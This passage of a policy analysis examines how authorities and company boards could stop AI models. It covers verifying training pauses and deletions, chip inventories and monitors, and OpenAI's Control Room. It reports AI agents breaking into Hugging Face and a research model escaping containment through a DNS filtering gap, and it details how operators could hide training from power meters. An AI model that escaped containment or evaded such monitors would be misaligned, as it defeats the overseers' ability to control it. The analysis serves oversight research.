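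CEPS also wants the EU to regulate download platforms, but it points out that the files spread through mirrors and torrents (downloads that users pass directly to one another) in many countries. An order to Hugging Face removes the most convenient source but leaves the others. Platforms can automatically detect an exact copy of a known file, but they would have trouble recognising altered copies. Storing the weights in a different number format, for example, changes the file while keeping almost the same model. A cloud company would have a similar problem if a customer uploaded a renamed and slightly retrained version.

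Most people use whatever is on their phone or in their office software, and few will set up a server to avoid a ban. South Korea's experience supports this a little, since stopping new downloads was enough to get concessions from DeepSeek. An order that makes a model inconvenient to use may be good enough for harms that depend on mass use. It does much less to stop people with a strong motive, who are the main worry with hacking or weapons.

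Convenience could also start to make the authority's job harder as open-weight models improve. CEPS cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between pairs of answers. If the top score was around 1,500, the gap was about 50 points, which under the usual rating formula means people would prefer the closed model in about 57% of comparisons. Arena measures which answers people like, so the gap in hacking or biology could be larger. Sharma reports that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. When an open model is nearly as good and costs less, ordinary businesses will adopt it even if they have no ban to avoid, and an authority that later tries to remove it will have to disrupt them too.

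### When a government restricts only hosted models

A government may be tempted to restrict only hosted models, because an order works best on them. Maldonado warns that this could push users towards models that no US authority can "patch, monitor, or switch off". She mentions American investors and executives who complained that the Fable 5 shutdown gave Chinese rivals time to catch up.

Restricting a hosted model can increase misuse if people move to an open model that nobody monitors, because the hosted model's provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model and the provider stops 600 of them. The government then takes the model offline. If 500 of the 1,000 move to an unmonitored open model and 90% of those succeed, the number of people who succeed rises from 400 to 450. If only 300 move, it falls to 270.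 With these success rates, the restriction increases misuse if more than about 44% of the people move.

The evidence that people would move to open-weight models is mostly indirect. Anthropic found that a Chinese open-weight model could reproduce the results that had alarmed the government, so a substitute existed for that task at least. Microsoft says in its letter that organisations want assurance they won't be locked into a single provider, although Microsoft also earns money by hosting open models. Maldonado gives no figures for how many customers switched during the shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. Most customers could have moved to another hosted American model, such as Opus 4.8, without learning to run a model themselves.

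Many users who choose an open model will rent access to it from a cloud company, and an authority can order that company to stop providing it. Only users who run the weights on their own machines are completely beyond the authority's reach, and they probably include a disproportionate share of the people it was worried about.

Maldonado would require the government to show that the dangerous ability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems before it restricts an American closed model. That requirement would have been a useful test for the Fable 5 order, but in an emergency there may be no time to meet it. It could also become an excuse for never restricting anything, since even a poor imitation elsewhere might count as the same ability.

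Another answer is to restrict the open models as well. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against banning Chinese ones, because a ban would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to the US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. This argument is strong against a ban meant to protect American companies, but much weaker against a ban on one model that has failed a safety test. However, a ban of the second kind would still leave the model available to attackers outside the United States.

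## Checking that an order has been obeyed

When Malaysia blocked Grok, a reporter in Kuala Lumpur could test the block by sending the chatbot a prompt. Orders to pause training or delete a model have no such simple test. A developer that pauses a training run will probably give the idle chips other work, so its data centre draws about as much power as before. A deleted model stops answering outsiders, but so does a model that the company has moved to another disk or kept for its own staff. An outside observer therefore can't tell whether the company has obeyed, and regulators have mostly accepted its sworn statement.

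### Orders to delete algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has been ordering companies to delete algorithms since 2019. The first order required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part", according to the legal review site Jotwell. These orders are meant to stop companies from profiting from models trained on data they had no right to use.

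Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and developed face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Everalbum had 90 days to delete face data it had created without users' consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with biometric information from the app's users. For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

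In March 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo accepted similar terms over a weight-management app that had collected children's data without proper consent. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and had 90 days to destroy any models built with that data and swear that they had done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022).

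The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. An order the FTC proposed in December 2023 gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, as Levi, McTigue and colleagues explain in *Proposed FTC Order Suggests Blueprint for AI Adoption* (2024). Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to notify every third party that had received such material and require them to delete it. Its chief executive would have to certify every year that the company was following the order, according to the FTC.

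The Everalbum order gave the FTC several ways to check compliance. The company had to keep records that demonstrated its compliance and produce them within ten days of a written request. FTC staff could interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, pose as customers, and use the agency's ordinary powers to compel evidence. They could presumably have obtained server logs and looked for surviving copies. But the order didn't require a technical inspection, and searching the company's servers couldn't rule out a copy on a drive stored elsewhere.

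Everalbum, since renamed Paravision, filed its compliance report in May 2022. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, where the company says it "timely submitted written statements" confirming it. The published version includes about 30 signed forms acknowledging receipt of the order, but no technical evidence that anyone had deleted a model.

Paravision still sold face recognition software, and it told the FTC that it had not trained the software on anything collected through the app. An examiner could have tested that claim by checking whether the software recognised Ever's users unusually well. But the order required many of their photos to be destroyed, so the FTC would have needed to keep a sample beforehand.

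Sworn statements are still some evidence of compliance, especially if several people would have to keep a lie secret. Suppose ten employees know that their company has kept a forbidden model, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 65%. If only the founder knows, perjury is much less likely to be exposed. A company also has more reason to lie about a leading AI model worth billions of dollars than a pharmacy has to lie about its software for detecting shoplifters.

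The public may learn little about a deletion, as a case from April 2026 shows. The facial-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted 3 million photos it received from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. It also told the office of US Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, which could have been more than a decade.

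The FTC's settlement with OkCupid did not require any deletion. On the day the agency released it, commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The FTC may therefore gain little further experience of checking deletions. The audit clause in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act covers shutdown rather than deletion.

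### How many hidden chips would matter

A model file is easy to hide, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which gives an authority something physical to count. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026).

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. The chips together do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If a government then ordered a pause and the developer secretly kept 5% of the chips running, those 5,000 chips would need 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, to complete a run of the same size.

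An inventory that missed 5% of the chips would therefore be good enough to enforce a one-year pause on this developer, at least for a run that starts from nothing. The table shows how many hidden chips it would take to complete the run before a pause ended.

| Length of pause | Hidden chips needed | Share of 100,000 chips | Share of 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 32,000 | 32% | 3.2% |
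| 6 months | About 16,000 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | About 8,000 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 2 years | About 4,000 | 4% | 0.4% |

The number of hidden chips matters more than the percentage. To enforce a one-year pause in a country with a million chips of this kind, an inventory has to account for more than 99% of them. If the country has 10 million, the inventory can miss only about one in 1,250.

These figures are too optimistic if the developer has already done most of the training. If it had completed 90% of the run and saved a checkpoint before the pause, the hidden 5,000 chips could finish the rest in about 58 days. An authority might therefore want to take custody of the checkpoint, although it would have the usual trouble establishing that no other copy existed.

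Better training methods also make small numbers of chips more useful. If they halve the computing power required, the hidden 5,000 chips would need about nine and a half months instead of 19. Scher and Thiergart, who discuss this problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), would ideally exempt data centres too small for large-scale training from checks, but a developer could split a large run among several sites that each look harmless.

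An inventory could start with the manufacturers, since few companies make the most advanced chips and they know how many they have sold. The authority would compare those sales with what each buyer declares, then visit a sample of sites and check serial numbers. Resold, broken and smuggled chips would cause most of the discrepancies. Cloud companies could report which customers rent thousands of chips for weeks at a time, as they already need this information for billing. A customer could split its order among several providers, so someone would have to combine the reports.

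According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite images, including infrared ones, might help find undeclared data centres. They work better for large sites. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a hidden site with 5,000 chips draws 7.5 megawatts. That is a lot for a warehouse but far below the 50 megawatts at which the draft US grid rules would require a site to register.

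### Telling training from other work

A developer can use the same chips to train a model and to answer users' questions. If an order pauses only training, the authority has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp showed in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a probe on a chip's power supply can provide much of this information. They recorded one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training was identifiable partly because the chip regularly updates the model's weights, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the current.

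*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' built-in sensors instead, without slowing them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that this method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. For some disguises that the methods had not learned to recognise, detection fell as low as 43% with the built-in sensors and 48% with the external probe, although a further test of the probe's data restored its detection rate to at least 98%. Another weakness of the built-in sensors is that they are part of the operator's own machine.

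In November, Kimpson tested a different approach, in which an inspector first records what the permitted work looks like and then treats anything else as suspicious, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. The test covered 23.4 hours of recordings from a single H200. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

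At that false alarm rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, far too many for inspectors to follow up every one. The rate is imprecise, though, because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and respond when thousands of chips triggered them together, as would happen in most large training runs.

The bigger problem is the initial recording. If it leaves out some permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least alerts the inspector. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and later raise no alarm. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures, but not all, so an inspector would need to control the machines closely during the recording. Kimpson trained only a small model on one chip and did not test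 the monitor against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to it.

### How much work a power meter can miss

Detecting that some training has happened is easier than measuring how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this second problem. The energy used by a chip in a given period is the sum of three parts:

energy = declared operations × their energy cost + hidden operations × their energy cost + overhead

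The inspector sees only the total. The energy cost of an operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator could do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. The meter would then show the same total as for an honest operator whose declared work was more expensive. This gives a limit on the hidden work:

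hidden operations ≤ (range of cost per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

On Nvidia A100 chips, the declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, while hidden operations could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared format over the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a format that runs twice as fast.

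That worst case assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once, which may be physically impossible. But the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The limit on hidden capacity fell to 0.059 when the inspector could rerun the declared work under the conditions observed on the chip and the other restrictions they considered also applied.

Even 0.059 would be a lot for the developer with 100,000 chips. At full speed, the chips could do 10²⁰ operations per second, so 5.9% of that would complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about six and a half months. At 0.41, it would take 28 days. It would probably take longer in practice, because a developer would struggle to combine spare moments on 100,000 busy chips into an efficient training run. The measurements also come from individual chips of an older type. Still, they suggest that finding every chip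 but monitoring them only with power meters can leave more room for cheating than missing 5% of the chips.

### Signed logs and partial re-running

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a more direct check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, which inspectors could later retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the training and compare the results. Shavit also wanted to monitor the chip supply chain, since a developer could otherwise use chips that nobody was checking.

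A chip could sign each entry in such a log with a secret key, so that inspectors could detect forged or altered entries. But a signature only helps if the operator can't extract the key or feed false readings to the signing software. Kimpson and colleagues write that trustworthy readings from inside a chip require tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring software, and that neither exists yet.

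Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting the equipment on the data centre's network cables instead. The process has four steps:

1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, so the developer's secrets stay private. The developer stores the original data.
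3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it gives the same output.

The inspector doesn't need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With one false record in 1,000, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however much traffic there is. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a large hidden business than a single forbidden file.

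The device would also remove ways for a developer to hide messages, such as in the exact timing of data packets. It is intended for sites with 100,000 chips or more but so far exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest amount for parts.

Even a perfect version would check only what goes in and out. It couldn't directly stop a developer from training a model inside the building, although getting the weights or the model's answers out would be harder. Someone would also have to make sure there were no secret cables or radio links. AI computations are also hard to repeat exactly, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change the output. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, and a cheat may try to hide among them.

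### Inspectors on site

On-site inspectors can catch some of what these devices miss. They can compare the chips with the inventory, look for extra cables, protect the measuring equipment and make surprise visits. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require countries to accept continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

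If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the treaty would require the operator to switch them off. Inspectors or other approved methods would continually confirm that they stayed off. This is by far the easiest state to verify, since a chip without power can't train anything. But it also stops the chatbots and medical software that could have kept running during a training pause. If the chips rent for an illustrative $2 an hour each, switching off 100,000 of them costs $4.8 million a day in lost rent alone.

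Most of this research is for treaties between rival states, where each side expects the other to cheat and doesn't want to give away its secrets. A regulator that has ordered a domestic company to pause has an easier job. It may be able to question engineers under oath, reward whistleblowers and obtain bills from electricity and cloud companies. These powers might be enough to check a pause of a few months without any new devices, as long as the regulator can also legally enter the site, as South Korea's science minister can.

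### Location checks in chips

An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone moves a chip, so some US lawmakers want chips to help report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would require a way to track the chips through facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

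Location signals, the toughest of the three options, could work by timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer. The method relies on a key inside the chip staying secret, because another machine with a copy of the key could answer in the chip's place.

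Such checks could make an inventory much harder to evade. If 100,000 chips had to reply every day and 0.1% failed to do so for ordinary reasons, an authority would expect about 100 missing replies a day. If 5,000 chips were moved to a hidden site and stopped replying, the authority would notice. But the replies wouldn't show whether a chip was training a model, and older chips without the feature wouldn't reply.

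In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said the representatives never put this in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster is right, an engineer's belief that tracking is possible is weaker evidence than a test on thousands of chips whose owners are trying to evade it.

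By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still a bill. In mid-November, lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee approved attaching three export-control bills to the defence package. The most prominent was the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Such a ban would make smuggling more profitable, which strengthens the case for location checks.

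### Remote disabling and the fear of hidden controls

Remote disabling goes further than location reporting because it lets someone at a distance make a chip unusable. One version requires the chip to obtain a new digital licence at regular intervals, and Nitzberg's proposal for a message every minute is an extreme case. An authority that issued the licences would have less need to ask whether a company had obeyed an order to stop, because it could let the licences for the company's chips expire. It would still have to make sure that nobody had bypassed the mechanism.

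Nvidia has opposed this kind of control. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip would create a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in government access, which failed after researchers found flaws in it. He said phone tracking and remote wiping are different because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

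On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American proposals for location tracking and claims that remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Supporters of location checks can reply that most of these objections apply to remote disabling. A chip that only signs an answer to a location request gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that can be shut down remotely. The manufacturer could publish the design so that customers knew what the feature did. Publishing it seems a good answer to the Clipper comparison, but a weaker one to China's suspicion, since a published design doesn't prove that the chip contains nothing else.

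That problem may not have a technical solution soon. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for hidden changes, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An American inspector would have the same difficulty with a Chinese chip. This is one reason to put the measuring equipment outside the chip, where both sides can examine it. The buyer then doesn't have to trust a hidden part of the chip, but someone has to install and guard equipment at every site, and the results with power meters show how much such equipment can miss.

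Remote disabling could also reduce the number of chips an authority can reach, because foreign customers would have the same reason to avoid American chips that the Fable 5 order gave them to avoid American models. If Chinese companies switched to Chinese-made chips, those chips would have no American licence to expire and would not appear in an inventory based on American manufacturers' sales.

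## Company boards with the power to stop a model

A company's directors should find it easier than a regulator would to check whether staff have obeyed an order, because the engineers who know work for the company. But most directors are part-time and learn about models mainly from the managers they oversee. To stop a model, they usually have to tell those same managers to do it.

### What directors can do in law

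OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. The board can refuse a release, cancel a training run or dismiss the chief executive. A majority vote at a meeting is normally enough, and directors can meet by phone. Each director has a right to inspect company records for purposes related to the job.

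A director's right to request information helps only if the director knows what to ask for. Delaware's Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had seen positive tests for listeria, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court let the case against the directors proceed because a board must at least try to set up a system that brings the company's central safety risks to its attention. A court would probably apply the same duty to an AI developer's board and the risks of its models. But the duty requires only a good-faith effort, so a board can meet it with a reporting system that works badly.

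### What OpenAI's directors learned late

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter. Managers may have thought it too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and already sold access to similar models. Either way, the directors lacked the first of the six abilities, seeing the system, so they could not have discussed the release beforehand or blocked it.

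Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such releases, and it had not approved this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account and later confirmed it. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

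In this case the directors had a rule but no way to verify whether anyone was following it. Hagey describes another episode in which checking took little effort. Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork, which showed approval for only one.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, soon offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion depended on the company surviving. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the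 four directors who had voted for the dismissal had left the board.

Of the six abilities, the directors failed at carrying out the order. The failure was unusual because they completed the legal act immediately but couldn't make it last. A board has compelled ability only while its staff are willing to work for it, and staff can all refuse at once if another employer has the money to hire them.

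The case is weaker evidence about stopping a model. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that a loss of trust had caused the dismissal, rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. ChatGPT kept running throughout. Staff might well accept an order to pause one training run, which would threaten far fewer jobs than the removal of a popular leader. An order to withdraw the company's main product would be closer to what happened in 2023.

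In May 2024, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departing director, argued in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments therefore need to regulate AI companies. OpenAI's new board tried to strengthen its own oversight instead.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and it became an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

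Its current powers come from commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints that company's directors and can remove them. The commitments also include the following:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security in both the development and the deployment of models.
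- It can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't sit on the business's board but may attend that board's meetings and must receive information about safety and security.
- When the business's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission and not the shareholders' returns.

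The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but the models in the worst incidents of 2026 were still in testing. The committee could argue that a training pause is a mitigation measure, as the European Commission would have to under the AI Act. It has a better fallback than the Commission because the Foundation can replace the business's directors, who can stop anything the company does. That would take days at least, and it would be awkward because the two boards overlapped heavily when OpenAI made the commitments.

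The committee's information comes largely from management. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee therefore sees a question after managers have framed and answered it. In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential.

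OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European law. Important changes to the framework also go to the committee for oversight, and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. In the framework's incident procedure, however, staff assess an incident's severity, notify "appropriate internal teams" and contain it, and neither the committee nor the subsidiary's directors have a role in those steps.

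If the AI Office ordered OpenAI to restrict a model, the order would presumably go to OpenAI Ireland. The Irish directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, but the framework describes no technical channel through which they could stop a model. They would have to pass the order on and, like the AI Office, rely on others to carry it out.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main safeguard is less direct, because it works through the choice of directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees who have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit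 Trust* (2023), the number of directors the Trust elects was to grow over time.

The Trust's power to choose directors doesn't include a right to give orders about models, though Anthropic says the Trust also advises the board and the company's leaders. If the trustees wanted a model stopped, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The new directors would owe their duties to Anthropic and might still disagree with the trustees.

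Even the Trust's majority on the board was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that by October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. If the Trust's three directors had voted to halt a model and the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had voted against, the halt would have failed. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat, but it would have struggled to do so during an emergency.

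Anthropic changed the arrangement when it prepared to list its shares. It filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders now have a Class F share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes control only once enough founders have left.

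Founders and employees are roughly the groups that reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. They had to threaten to destroy the company to do it, but at Anthropic they would have a recognised way to win. That should make a dispute less chaotic, and it gives the Trust less reason to start one. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety, and takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless its rivals do.

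The Trust has some access to information. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, before going ahead with a model that had reached a new level of capability, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust. The trustees could object but could not veto the decision, and the evidence came from the people who wanted to proceed.

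| Body | What it can order | Where its information comes from | Known staff and technical channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Mitigation measures, including a halt to a release | Company leaders, and the business's board meetings, which its chair may attend | No public sign of its own engineers or its own means of stopping a model |
| OpenAI Ireland's board | Acts of the Irish company, which provides the models in the EU | The company's risk assessments and reports | None described in the framework |
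| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing about a model directly. It elects and removes some directors | Company leaders and directors | No public sign of either |

Either company may have private arrangements that go further. A committee chair could have an engineer's phone number and an informal understanding with the head of security. But that understanding is hard to rely on in a dispute with the head of security's boss.

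### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped work on its most capable models. Before the first pause, its managers knew no more than a distant board would have. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until about a week after it happened. During that week, even a director with the technical ability to shut the models down would have known of no reason to do so.

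OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what followed. The company first stopped its leading models from producing output in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and restarted those it judged safe. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks, on the newest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. On 7 August, the company had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework.

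The announcement also set out who should act on future alarms. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. In the most serious cases, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, but not to directors. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". This gives ordinary employees the authority to stop a very expensive experiment and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

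The second pause came after a research model escaped on 20 September. The model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

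OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume only after checking its fixes and testing them against further simulated attacks. The company abandoned the run that had escaped and planned to start a new one. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the stronger containment the company had in place when it resumed training.

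Public accounts suggest that management made the decision in both cases. The August announcement describes the pause as the company's decision and mentions neither the board nor its committee. In September an employee stopped the run, and the company announced the wider pause. The committee may have been consulted privately, or may even have insisted, but there is no public evidence that directors ordered either pause. The two cases therefore show that OpenAI's managers can stop their own work when they want to, but not what would happen if the board wanted a pause and the managers did not.

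### A halt within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI described a new system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alarm or pause the job themselves.
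2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The halt takes effect at most 35 seconds after the order. The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions and may briefly act on an old one. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default, so an agent can't keep itself running by attacking Control Room.

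If this had worked on 20 September, the last stage would have taken 35 seconds instead of two and a half hours. Raising and acknowledging the alert would still have taken up to about 18 minutes before that. Making the halt instantaneous would save only another 35 seconds, while halving the time to detection could save seven minutes. Faster detection would have mattered even more in the Hugging Face break-in, which took a week to detect.

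Refusing further output also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A program it started might keep running, and any password it stole would still be compromised. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says its public services have separate means of taking a model down, so a director who wanted to stop ChatGPT would need a different channel.

Which jobs Control Room hears about depends on monitoring. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps in July. OpenAI had widened its monitoring in August to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its model Sol, and every use of Astra with tools.

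The known route to a halt runs from the monitoring system, or from staff responding to an alert, to Control Room. OpenAI hasn't publicly described a way for a director to start one. The board can order the chief executive to have a job stopped, and any capable employee could then stop it within a minute. Directors are therefore better able than any regulator to compel someone to carry out the technical steps. But their order has to go through the chief executive, who may be the person they disagree with.

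### Whether directors should have their own controls

There are good reasons not to give directors a halt button. Directors don't follow training runs from hour to hour, so they would often press it too late or for a bad reason. Someone could trick or blackmail them into pressing it, or steal their credentials and press it. Because Control Room refuses all requests when it is off, anyone able to switch it off could stop all of OpenAI's leading research at once. The button would also make responsibility unclear, because managers who know the board has it may feel less bound to stop a dangerous run themselves and can blame the directors for not acting.

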